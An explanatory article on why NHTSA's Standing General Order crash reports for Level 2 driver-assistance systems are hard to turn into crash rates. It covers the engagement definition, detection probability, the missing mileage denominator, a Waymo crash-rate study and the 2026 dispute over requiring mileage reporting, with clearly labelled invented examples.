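# Why Level 2 driver-assistance crash records are hard to turn into crash rates

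## What the records are, and what a crash rate requires

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required carmakers and certain other companies to report crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system was in use at impact or shortly before it. The requirement comes from Standing General Order 2021-01, usually called the General Order. NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable spreadsheets, so anyone can count how many each manufacturer has filed in a few minutes. Estimating risk from that count is much harder. A manufacturer may have filed many reports because its system is dangerous, because it has more cars on the road, or because it hears about a larger share of their crashes.

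### Level 2 systems and automated driving systems

The engineering society SAE defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. A Level 1 system can help with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can handle both at once in some circumstances. On a highway, a Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to steer or brake. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are well-known examples. Millions of vehicles already have Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency posts the crash data.

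Levels 3 to 5 make up the other category, the automated driving system (ADS). An ADS performs the whole driving task, usually only within set conditions such as certain roads, weather or times of day. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, describes the differences between the three levels. A person in a Level 3 car must take back control when the system prompts them. The people in a Level 4 car are passengers as long as the car is within its set conditions. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

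A driver using a Level 2 system is responsible for watching it and stepping in when needed, so a count of crashes under Level 2 control reflects how well the system and driver worked together, not just how well the software performed.

A vehicle is *equipped* if it has a Level 2 system, and the system is *engaged* only while it is in use. An equipped car may cover most of its miles with the system off, because the trip is on city streets or because the owner dislikes the feature, and a crash on one of those trips is not evidence of how the system performs. The General Order covers only crashes with an engaged system, but it defines the term broadly. A system counts as engaged if it was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the crash's end, so the records include a crash in which the driver turned the system off 20 seconds before hitting a truck. An attempt to switch the system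 on also counts, even if the car rejected the attempt.

"Equipped" and "engaged" are easy to confuse. NHTSA titles its Level 2 charts "Level 2 ADAS-Equipped Vehicles" (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance system), but it explains in the text beside them that it sorts the crashes by the type of system that companies reported as engaged.

### Why NHTSA issued the order, and what it covers

NHTSA already received early-warning reports from manufacturers before 2021, but its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, written to justify the newer reports, explain why the older ones suited these technologies badly. The older reports covered a limited set of deaths and injuries, and only where a third party had made a claim or alleged a defect. Manufacturers submitted them quarterly, too late for the agency to get investigators to a crash while it was still worth examining. The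 reports also did not identify which vehicles had a Level 2 system or an ADS.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the original order, raises a particular concern about Level 2 systems, their "unconventional division of responsibility between the vehicle and its human driver". It adds that misuse, including overreliance by drivers, may create a foreseeable risk and so a potential safety defect, and cites a 1975 court decision about the foreseeable misuse of pickup trucks. On that reasoning, a system that works exactly as its engineers intended could still be defective if drivers predictably stop watching the road. The agency was in a hurry, and its *Request for Emergency Processing of Information Collection Request* (2021) went to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which has to approve such data collections, on June 28, 2021, the day before the date on the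 order.

Only companies that NHTSA has named in the order and served with it must report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a May 2026 notice, put the number of such companies at 106. They include carmakers, parts suppliers and developers of automated driving systems. Car owners and independent dealers have no duty to report. A named company that fails to report on time, in full and truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

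For a Level 2 system, a company must report a crash if it happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States, if the system was engaged in the sense just described, and if at least one of these things followed:

- someone died;
- someone went to a hospital for medical treatment;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, meaning anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist.

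These criteria can be met even if the injured person was not in the Level 2 car, and the airbag may be in any vehicle involved. The Level 2 car also does not have to touch anything. If it swerves and another driver hits a barrier to avoid it, both vehicles count as involved under the order. An allegation that the Level 2 car contributed to the crash is enough for it to count.

In another respect, the criteria are narrow. A manufacturer does not have to report a Level 2 crash, even one that totals the car, unless someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user. Earlier versions of the order also covered Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Companies with an ADS must still report tow-aways and many crashes that only damage property, so the totals in the ADS and Level 2 files are not comparable.

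### One crash, from impact to public file

In an invented case, a woman is driving home on an interstate highway on Thursday, November 6, 2025, with her car's Level 2 system on. Traffic ahead slows. She notices late and brakes, which switches the system off, and three seconds later she runs into a sedan and pushes it into the truck in front. The sedan's airbags deploy, but hers do not.

The crash now meets every criterion, but nobody has to report it to NHTSA yet. The duty to report begins when a company has *notice*, which the order defines as information from any source and in any form, whether or not the company has verified it. Notice can come from a signal from the car, a newspaper story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. This car sends no signal. On Tuesday, November 18, the driver phones the manufacturer to complain that the car was steering itself and failed to slow down, and she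 mentions the sedan's airbags. The manufacturer now has notice, twelve days after the crash, and must file within five calendar days. The fifth day is a Sunday, but the order gives no extra time for weekends on these reports.

A company employee fills in a form on NHTSA's online portal, giving the vehicle, the place, what the car hit, the source of the information, whether the system was engaged, and a short narrative. If the company cannot answer a question, it must explain why. It must file whether or not it believes the customer, but it does not have to investigate further. NHTSA estimates that a report takes about two hours of staff time, with one hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from a manager, a lawyer and a computer specialist.

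On December 9 a lawyer for the sedan's driver writes to the manufacturer and mentions that an ambulance took his client to a hospital. Crash severity is one of the items a company must keep up to date, so the manufacturer must send NHTSA an updated report by January 15, 2026. The agency expects about 9 percent of Level 2 reports to need an update of this kind.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports in a monthly data file, where each row gives the manufacturer, the model and model year, the type of road and the other details from the form. NHTSA removes the day from the date and the last six characters from the vehicle identification number. The manufacturer may also claim confidentiality for the name of the system's version, the narrative, and whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for. If it claims all three, a reader can still learn, for example, that a certain model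 crashed in November 2025 with a Level 2 system engaged, that an airbag deployed and that someone went to a hospital, but not much about how the crash happened. An updated report keeps its report number but gets a new version number, so one crash can take up more than one row.

If the driver had not phoned and the lawyer had not written, the crash would still have happened, but the file would have contained less information.

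### Purpose, scale and legal status

NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects, and a thin, unverified report is good enough for that purpose. Its staff read individual reports and pick out the crashes that deserve a closer look. They then use other powers to establish what happened, such as inspecting the vehicle and the site, demanding information from the company or opening a defect investigation. Speed matters more than completeness in this work, so an allegation is enough to trigger the reporting deadline. NHTSA says it did not design the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, and it has declined to add mileage to the form.

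In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA estimates that about 43 companies will file 3,704 Level 2 reports a year, or roughly ten a day. That averages 86 per company, though NHTSA expects some to file far more than others. The annual total is inexact because it includes projections for changed criteria and growing sales. NHTSA first considered it a high-end estimate but now finds it consistent with the reports it has received under the current rules.

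For automated driving systems (ADS), the corresponding estimate is 5,425 reports a year from 67 companies. Nearly half of those reports (2,615) concern less serious crashes of a kind that Level 2 manufacturers never have to report, and companies that run their own ADS fleets usually know when one of their vehicles has hit something. The estimate therefore doesn't show that ADS crash more than Level 2 systems.

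The current version of the order was issued on April 24, 2025, took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028, three years from its issue. The order also needs OMB's approval, because under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB control number. OMB granted approval for three years on March 6, 2023. In May 2026 NHTSA asked OMB to reinstate it for another three years, but it is unclear whether OMB has done so.

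NHTSA also intends to turn the order into a permanent regulation, listed in the federal regulatory agenda as RIN 2127-AM63. The law firm Sidley expected the rule to largely codify the existing order, perhaps with a wider scope. In late May 2026 NHTSA still planned to write the rule. According to *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a client alert from the law firm Honigman, the agency was considering whether to make companies report "deployed fleet numbers and vehicle miles traveled", which the current records lack and any crash rate requires.

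### From a count of reports to a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes of a defined kind divided by exposure, the amount of driving during which such a crash could have happened. Analysts measure exposure in miles, hours or vehicles. For crashes reported under the General Order, the matching exposure is driving with the Level 2 system engaged, plus up to 30 seconds after each time it disengages, because crashes in that window also count. The total mileage of equipped cars would overstate this exposure.

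The public files contain neither the number of crashes nor the exposure. They contain reports. The link between the three runs as follows. If reportable crashes happen at a true rate of λ per million miles, then M million miles of exposure will produce λ × M of them on average. Only some of these reach the database. Write p for the *detection probability*, the chance that a reportable crash comes to the company's notice, that the company sees it is reportable, and that it enters the database. Then:

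expected reports = true crash rate × exposure × detection probability

or, in symbols, R = λ × M × p.

The detection probability, p, is a product, so it can be low even when each factor is fairly high. Suppose a manufacturer hears about 60 percent of its reportable crashes, can tell that the system was engaged in 80 percent of those, and reports all of the crashes it identifies this way. Then p is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.48, and more than half of the crashes are missing even though the company followed the rules.

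An analyst who has only the files knows R and none of the three terms on the right. Many combinations fit. In this table, where all the numbers are invented, four very different situations lead to the same count:

| True rate (crashes per million miles) | Exposure (million miles) | Detection probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 1.5 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 0.3 | 180 |
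| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 180 |

The highest true rate in the table is more than seven times the lowest. Knowing the mileage would help only partly, because reports divided by miles give the true rate λ multiplied by p, the share of crashes detected. With 180 reports over 400 million miles, the apparent rate is 0.45 per million miles. The true rate is 0.5 if the manufacturer detects nine crashes in ten, but 1.5 if it detects three in ten.

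Comparisons between manufacturers run into the same trouble. For manufacturers A and B, the ratio of reports is

R(A) / R(B) = [λ(A) / λ(B)] × [M(A) / M(B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

and only the first bracket on the right concerns safety. If A has 180 reports and B has 60, A's system may crash three times as often per mile. But the two systems may equally have the same crash rate and the same mileage, with A detecting 90 percent of its crashes and B 30 percent.

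Actual report counts vary randomly around the expected number. For rare, independent crashes, the typical deviation is about the square root of that number, or about 13 for an expected 180 reports (7 percent) and 2 for an expected 4 (50 percent). More years of reports shrink this random error in percentage terms, but they don't reduce the error from not knowing M or p.

The weaknesses of the records affect different parts of the formula. Crashes that a manufacturer never hears about lower the detection probability, and they lower it unevenly because only some cars alert their makers over a wireless connection. When it is unclear whether the system was on, a company may leave out a crash that belongs in the file, which also lowers detection, or report one that does not belong, which inflates the count in a way the formula has no term for. Duplicate reports inflate the left-hand side because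 the formula assumes one report per crash. A change in the reporting criteria alters what λ measures, so a drop in reports afterward may reflect only the new definition. The middle term, exposure, is missing because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have built or how far those vehicles have traveled.

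## The missing denominator: miles, hours and vehicles

In the General Order, NHTSA asks companies only for reports on individual crashes. It does not ask how many vehicles a company has on the road, how far people drove them, or for how many hours. A company with no crashes to report sends nothing, so a carmaker may be missing from the Level 2 file because its system is excellent or because it has very few customers.

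When NHTSA released the first data in June 2022, it explained that manufacturers held the figures on vehicles and mileage and did not report them, so the data "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another". NHTSA still warns on its current data page that a company with more crashes may simply operate more vehicles for many more miles.

### The "Mileage" column

The older data files have a column called "Mileage". NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the files for reports received up to mid-2025, defines it as the car's odometer reading when it crashed. An odometer counts every mile since the car left the factory, including miles driven with the Level 2 system off and miles from before the period under study. A bigger problem is that the files list only cars that crashed, and the cars that did not crash drove nearly all of the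 miles.

Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 equipped cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year, for a total of 1.2 billion miles. In one year, 50 of them have a reportable crash, and the odometers of those 50 cars show an average of 30,000 miles. An analyst who adds up those readings gets 1.5 million miles and a rate of 33 crashes per million miles. The rate over the 1.2 billion miles that all the equipped cars drove that year is 0.042 per million, so the analyst's figure is 800 times too high.

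It would also be useless for comparing manufacturers, because the number of crashes cancels out:

50 / (50 × 30,000) = 1 / 30,000

A crash rate calculated from the odometer readings of crashed cars depends only on how far those cars had traveled on average. Five crashes and 5,000 crashes would give the same rate if the average reading were the same. A manufacturer whose crashed cars averaged 60,000 miles would look twice as safe as one whose crashed cars averaged 30,000.

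The mileage column could still show that many crashes involve nearly new cars, whose owners may still be learning what the system can do. But a finding that 40 percent of the crashed cars had fewer than 10,000 miles on them would be worrying only if cars that new did much less than 40 percent of all driving with the system on, and the files do not contain that share either.

### Four ways to measure exposure

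The simplest denominator is the number of equipped vehicles, which a manufacturer can get from its production records without data from the cars. Crashes per vehicle can help an insurer, or a regulator planning its workload, predict how many Level 2 crashes a fleet will have in a year. It is a poor measure of safety because it rises when owners use the system more. The total number of crash reports also rises as more people buy these cars, even if the risk per mile stays the same. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the United States, reports that more than a quarter of model year 2021 vehicles and about a third of 2023 ones had Level 2 features, and that a hands-on version was available in roughly half of model year 2025 vehicles.

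Another possible denominator is the total miles that equipped vehicles travel. This accounts for some owners driving more than others, but it includes miles driven with the system off. It would suit a count of all crashes of equipped vehicles, whether or not the system was on, but the General Order does not collect that count.

Miles driven with the system engaged are the closest match for the crashes the order covers. Dividing crashes by those miles estimates the risk of covering a given distance under Level 2 control. Engaged miles slightly understate the exposure because the order also covers crashes within 30 seconds after the system is switched off. At 60 mph a car travels half a mile in that time, so a driver who switches the system off once every ten engaged miles adds up to 5 percent to the exposure.

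Crashes per hour with the system engaged measure the risk of supervising it for a given time. Time may be the more natural unit if the main danger is a driver who stops paying attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by car insurers, says the monotony of supervising can wear down a driver's attention. It makes this point in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release that contrasts robotaxis with Level 2 cars.

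Converting between the last two takes only the average speed:

crashes per hour = crashes per mile × miles per hour

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between makers. In an invented example, Maker A has 200 crashes in 2 billion engaged miles at an average of 60 mph, and Maker B has 20 crashes in 100 million engaged miles at an average of 25 mph. The table also assumes that A has 1 million equipped cars and B has 200,000, that each car travels 12,000 miles in the year, and that both makers detect every crash.

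| Denominator | Maker A | Maker B | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (crash count) | 200 | 20 | A |
| Equipped vehicles | 2.0 per 10,000 | 1.0 per 10,000 | A |
| All miles of equipped vehicles | 0.017 per million | 0.008 per million | A |
| Engaged miles | 0.10 per million | 0.20 per million | B |
| Engaged hours | 6.0 per million | 5.0 per million | A |

Maker A has ten times as many crashes as Maker B but half as many per engaged mile. A has more crashes per vehicle because its customers use the system for about 17 percent of their driving, compared with about 4 percent for B's customers. A also has more crashes per engaged hour because its cars cover 60 miles in that time, while B's cover 25.

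A 30-mile trip under Level 2 control helps reconcile the last two rows. With A's system, the trip takes half an hour and carries a crash risk of 3 in a million. With B's, it takes an hour and 12 minutes and the risk is 6 in a million. B's driver faces slightly less risk per minute, but the trip lasts more than twice as long. A commuter who has to cover the distance anyway would care about the risk per trip, whereas someone studying how long drivers can stay alert might prefer the hourly rate.

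B has only 20 crashes, so chance also affects both comparisons. The 95 percent confidence interval for B's rate per mile runs from about 1.3 to 3.2 times A's, so the difference is probably real. Per hour, the interval for A's rate runs from about 0.8 to 1.9 times B's, so the two rates might well be equal.

A fair comparison of two systems would need the engaged miles on each type of road, because highways, city streets and heavy traffic have different hazards. Total engaged miles and hours are not enough to show which system is better. They give an average speed, which only suggests where a system was used. An average of 60 mph suggests highways, and 25 mph suggests city streets or heavy traffic.

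### What Waymo's mileage made possible

Researchers have calculated a crash rate from General Order reports, but for a Level 4 system. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by IIHS, compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same cities. The comparison was possible because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and year, although no federal rule requires it to.

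They started with 1,692 Level 4 records from July 2021 to December 2024, from Waymo and other companies. Removing duplicates and superseded versions left 977 separate incidents. They then read the narratives and set aside 239 of these, about a quarter, for one or more of three reasons:

- the incident did not happen on a public road (88);
- it was not really a crash, as when a parking gate came down on a car (76);
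- a person was driving manually, beyond a last-moment attempt to avoid the crash (107).

Two more narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with police statistics on human drivers. A driver who scuffs a bumper rarely calls the police, but until the rules changed in 2025, a robotaxi company had to report such a scrape. The three researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. At least two had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the crashes where this didn't happen. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups to be cautious. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

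For human drivers, the team took police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates from the same urban areas. They left out interstates and freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate. They counted each vehicle involved, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice, because the denominator includes both cars' mileage. This gave about 900,000 involvements in 222 billion miles.

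| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| Total | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The difference was larger for crashes with injuries, at 81 percent, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. The Austin figure is based on two crashes and means very little.

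The result depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes a person would report. Dividing all 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in their sample by 50 million miles gives 7.4 per million, well above the human rate. Counting only the 25 definite "yes" cases gives 0.5 per million. Both calculations use the same mileage, so an accurate denominator does not help much if the two sides of a comparison count different kinds of crashes. Still, for Waymo to match the human rate, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be ones that people normally report, and the researchers found only 64 even with the doubtful cases included. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the records and found them in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" ones and 16 percent of the rest, so their coding reflected at least some real difference among the crashes.

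The human data also has weaknesses. The San Francisco urban area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, and no mileage data by speed limit exists to correct for the difference. Federal mileage estimates can also be unreliable. In 2024, the estimate for Phoenix fell from 24.3 to 19.8 billion miles, while San Francisco's rose from 8.2 to 10.5 billion. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in how states report, but the shifts did not alter their conclusions.

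The team could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, because it had no usable mileage for the company. It coded Cruise's reports the same way as Waymo's and found 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported, against Waymo's 64. If Cruise had driven 40 million miles, its rate would be about 1.0 per million miles, lower than Waymo's. If it had driven 5 million, the rate would be 8.2. Crashes serious enough to report to the police made up 35 percent of Cruise's reports and 18 percent of Waymo's, but Cruise's higher percentage could come from having either more serious crashes or fewer minor ones.

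Level 2 manufacturers could not simply copy what Waymo does. A driverless taxi's system is always on, so its total mileage is also its engaged mileage. Waymo also runs and monitors its own fleet. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, who switch the system on and off as they like and may not tell the manufacturer about a crash. To calculate a comparable rate, a researcher would need the manufacturer to record how far each car drove with the system on and report the total.

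### The 2026 dispute over mileage

In March 2026 NHTSA invited comments on its plan to continue the General Order, and several organizations wrote about the missing mileage. They agreed that the counts were hard to interpret but disagreed on what to do about it.

In its letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage each month, by location and for its whole fleet. The recommendation came from the Waymo study, in which Teoh and colleagues also asked for separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. They warned that reading narratives one by one would become unworkable as fleets grew. IIHS suggested offsetting the burden on companies by dropping minor crashes that human drivers would not report, or by giving those a shorter form. Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), though it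 already publishes its mileage and would have little extra to do.

The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) made the more detailed proposal. It pointed out that if one technology has ten reported crashes and another has two, nobody can tell which is safer without knowing how much each is used. It asked for monthly miles and hours, with the system engaged and not engaged, by state or smaller area and, where possible, by type of road. This is almost exactly the information needed to compare Makers A and B. But Virginia asked for it only from commercial operators of automated driving systems, who track their fleets anyway. It left out privately owned Level 2 cars because manufacturers know little about what happens to a car after they sell it.

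Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organization, told NHTSA that many carmakers collect data for their own development work on how people use their vehicles. Its example was Ford, which federal crash investigators found was using wireless data to evaluate BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system. Consumer Reports argued that such companies should also have to look for crashes, but did not ask for mileage. Still, a company that regularly receives usage data from its cars could probably add up the miles driven with the system engaged, at least for connected cars.

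The Alliance for Automotive Innovation agreed with the researchers about the problem, writing that the data has limited use for meaningful analysis without the number of vehicles or miles traveled. It did not offer to supply either figure. It asked NHTSA to stop requiring Level 2 reports altogether, arguing that the agency can find defects through consumer complaints and the older early-warning reports. The alliance is right about the data's limits, but they don't justify ending the reports. Companies could supply a denominator, since the alliance's members know how many equipped cars they have built. Individual reports can also be useful without a rate, and NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

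NHTSA turned down both sides and left the order unchanged. It told those who wanted mileage that the order is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and that adding fleet mileage would change its focus and increase the burden. The agency can request mileage in a follow-up investigation if needed.

Engineers can identify some defects without a crash rate. A single well-documented crash, for example, can reveal that a system fails to detect a stopped truck. Rates matter more when NHTSA is deciding what to investigate, because twelve similar crashes are more alarming in a model with 20,000 cars on the road than in one with a million. NHTSA makes that decision before it asks the manufacturer for mileage. Even with that mileage, it needs figures from other manufacturers to judge whether the crash rate is unusual. Outside researchers can't use the data unless NHTSA publishes it.

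### Burden against benefit

NHTSA did not quantify the extra burden in its reply, but it has estimated the burden of the existing order. It estimates that the whole program takes companies 19,208 hours a year and costs about $2.4 million in labor, at an average of $126 an hour. Level 2 reports and updates account for 8,084 of those hours, or roughly $1 million, which is about $24,000 for each of the 43 manufacturers.

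The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers these estimates far too low because companies have to review every crash they hear about, including many that turn out not to be reportable. It cites about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the older early-warning rules between 2018 and 2022, though not all of them involved cars with driver assistance. If each took half an hour to review, which is only a guess, that would be 9,000 hours a year, more than NHTSA's entire figure for Level 2. The objection is reasonable for crash reports, but it doesn't apply to mileage, which companies can add up each month without reviewing any claims or allegations.

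If each of the 43 manufacturers spent eight hours a month preparing a mileage report, the total would be 4,128 hours a year, or about $520,000. That would increase the Level 2 reporting burden by half, but it is a small sum for an industry that sells nearly 16 million vehicles a year in the United States. The guess of eight hours assumes that the cars already send the data. A manufacturer whose cars do not would have to pay to design a wireless connection and a recording system, and it could do little about cars it has already sold.

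A sensible rule might therefore require different data from different companies. Every manufacturer could report the number of equipped vehicles by model and year at almost no cost. These counts would distinguish a model with 20,000 cars from one with a million, but they wouldn't show how much people use the system. Manufacturers with connected cars could also report engaged miles and hours for those cars, split by road type. Analysts would then have to count only those cars' crashes, since dividing all of a company's crashes by part of its mileage would make the rate too high.

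Better mileage data could also mislead. It would not correct for differences in how many crashes each manufacturer detects, yet the resulting rates would seem more authoritative than raw counts because they came from official figures. The rates would be most dependable for tracking one manufacturer over time, as long as its way of detecting crashes stayed the same. If its engaged miles doubled in a year while its crash reports rose by half, its reported crash rate would fall by a quarter, but the present files would show only the rise in reports.

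The question may come up again, because NHTSA told commenters that they may be able to comment on the order's scope if the agency proposes the permanent regulation. It made no promise about mileage, although the law firm Honigman has described a mileage requirement as one of the options the agency was considering for that rule. The resulting crash rates would depend on the wording. Maker A's rate would be twice Maker B's, as in the third row of the table above, if Level 2 manufacturers had to report only "vehicle miles traveled", but half of B's if they had to report engaged miles.

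## Was the system on? Engagement and the "unknown" code

Engaged miles are the right denominator for a crash rate only if the system was also engaged in the crashes being counted. The General Order defines "engaged" more broadly than most drivers would, and in some reports the manufacturer cannot tell whether the crash fits the definition.

### What counts as engaged

Under the order, a system counts as engaged if it was on, or if someone tried to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before a crash to the end of the crash. Failed attempts count, and NHTSA's current wording also includes attempts still under way at impact. A crash can therefore count as "engaged" even if the system never ran.

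The table applies the definition to six cases. Each crash happened on a public road and set off an airbag.

| Before the impact | Engaged under the order? |
|---|---|
| The driver braked and took over 2 seconds before | Yes |
| The driver switched the system off 25 seconds before | Yes |
| The driver switched the system off 35 seconds before | No |
| The driver pressed the button 10 seconds before, and the car refused | Yes |
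| The steering half of the system dropped out 12 seconds before, and the speed half stayed on | Yes |
| Only adaptive cruise control was on, for the whole trip | No, on the most sensible reading |

A driver who brakes 2 seconds before impact may be reacting to a hazard that the system missed. Investigators want to see that crash, but a rule that covered only crashes with the system engaged at impact would exclude it.

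The 25-second case is weaker evidence about the system. A driver could switch the system off on a highway exit ramp, steer and brake unaided to the bottom, and run into someone at the traffic light there, and the crash would still belong in the file.

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front but does not steer, so it is a Level 1 system. The order requires reports only for Level 2 and above, and its definition of "engaged" is meant to settle whether a Level 2 system or an ADS was engaged, so cruise control by itself should not count. The definition does, though, include attempts to engage "an ADAS", which the order elsewhere defines as Level 1 or Level 2. Taken alone, that phrase would cover a driver who tried to turn on cruise control.

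Drivers may not make this distinction clearly. In one of the fatal Ford crashes described below, the car switched several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and the Level 2 system within about ten minutes. A driver who tells the manufacturer that "cruise control was on" could mean either system.

### Why there is a 30-second window

The 30-second limit dates from the order's first year, when NHTSA (2021) described reportable crashes as those with a system engaged at the time of the crash or "immediately before" it. The agency revised its definition of "engaged" in the second amendment, which took effect on May 15, 2023, according to a law firm's client alert, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). Reports from before and after that date may therefore differ slightly in which crashes they include.

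NHTSA gives a general reason for the window. Its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the order covers crashes while a system is engaged "or immediately after it is in use", and that the reports should let the agency identify crashes that need follow-up. The order itself does not explain why the window is 30 seconds.

A wide window suits that purpose. Reading a report of an irrelevant crash takes an NHTSA analyst only a few minutes, but with a narrow window the agency could miss a system that hands control back too late. For a crash rate, the wide window is a problem because the count mixes crashes under Level 2 control with crashes under manual control.

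In its 2026 letter, IIHS asked NHTSA to record the SAE level in use immediately before impact, in addition to applying the 30-second test. Researchers could then identify which cars were being driven manually when they crashed. IIHS wrote mainly about Level 4 vehicles, but the change would arguably matter more for Level 2, where drivers are supposed to take over whenever something goes wrong.

Suppose a manufacturer files 100 crash reports for 500 million engaged miles. The system was still on at impact in 55 of the crashes. The driver had taken over in the 5 seconds before impact in 25, and earlier than that in the other 20.

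| Crashes counted | Number | Rate per million engaged miles |
|---|---|---|
| System on at impact | 55 | 0.11 |
| System on within 5 seconds of impact | 80 | 0.16 |
| System on within 30 seconds of impact | 100 | 0.20 |

None of these rates is wrong, but one manufacturer's 0.11 and another's 0.20 may differ only because their definitions do. Counting only crashes with the system on at impact would also favor a system that disengages a second before a collision. The level at impact would therefore be useful alongside the 30-second test but misleading as a replacement for it. NHTSA left the order unchanged, so the public files still have no field for the level at impact.

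### How the form records engagement

The form that companies used until June 2025 had a question labeled "Automation system engaged at the time of the incident". In NHTSA's copy of the form, the instruction beneath the question was to report the highest-level system engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Someone who read only the label could have applied a narrower test than the order requires.

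The answer appears in the public files under "Automation System Engaged?". NHTSA's guide to those older files lists three possible values:

- ADAS, for a driver-assistance system;
- ADS, for an automated driving system;
- "Unknown, see Narrative".

The reports have no code for a system that was off, because a company that knows the system was off does not have to report the crash. A company that has heard only an allegation must choose between "ADAS" and "Unknown". Two companies with the same customer complaint and no other data could reasonably choose differently.

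"Unknown" can also mean that the company does not know whether any system was on, or that it knows a system was on but not its level. The code refers readers to the narrative for an explanation, but the company may have claimed the narrative as confidential.

The current form has a further field for engagement status, and a company must send an update if it learns something new about that status. The California DMV's own collision template lists "Automation System Engaged?" and "Engagement Status" as separate fields. One status value, "Verified Engaged", appears beside Waymo crashes in Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a third-party copy of the federal records. The word "verified" suggests that the field separates confirmed engagement from engagement that is only alleged. If companies use the field consistently, analysts could exclude the unconfirmed cases and see how much a result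 depends on them.

### The "Other" file

NHTSA sorts the reports into three downloadable files: one for ADS, one for Level 2 systems and one called "Other". NHTSA explains on its data page that the "Other" file holds incidents for which the company did not report the type of system engaged. The agency also leaves reports coded "Unknown, see Narrative" out of its charts. A reader who relies on the charts or downloads only the Level 2 file misses these crashes.

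Reports can move between files when companies update them. Since November 2023, NHTSA has put all versions of a report in the same file, chosen based on the latest version. Suppose a company files a report in March without knowing whether the system was on, then gets data from the car in May showing that it was. The crash moves from the "Other" file to the Level 2 file, so the Level 2 total for March rises two months later. If the most recent crashes are also the most likely to have an unresolved code, the Level 2 file will tend to undercount crashes in the latest months.

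NHTSA's data page, whose charts run through May 15, 2026, does not give the share of unknowns, either overall or by company. A researcher would have to calculate it by downloading the Level 2 and "Other" files on the same day, keeping only the latest version of each report, merging reports about the same crash, and dividing each company's unknowns by its total. For a company that works on both Level 2 and automated driving systems, the researcher would also have to decide which total the unknowns belong to. Anyone who publishes a share should name the files and their date, because later updates can change it.

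Federal investigators counted 35 Level 2 reports from Ford in NHTSA's data files through December 2025, but the charts on NHTSA's website showed 31, or 11 percent fewer. The investigators thought NHTSA had probably decided that some of the crashes did not need reporting, for instance because the system was off. The charts also exclude reports coded "unknown," which could explain some of the gap.

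### Why engagement goes unrecorded

Nearly every new car has an event data recorder, usually inside the module that controls the airbags. When the car's speed changes suddenly, the recorder saves a few seconds of data from before the impact, such as the speed and whether the driver was braking. The federal rule on what these recorders must store, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require them to store whether a Level 2 system was on.

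In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened the rule's required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 readings a second, but it added nothing about automation. Even if a carmaker voluntarily included the Level 2 status, a 20-second recording would cover only part of the General Order's 30-second window. If the driver switched the system off 25 seconds before impact, the recording would show only manual driving.

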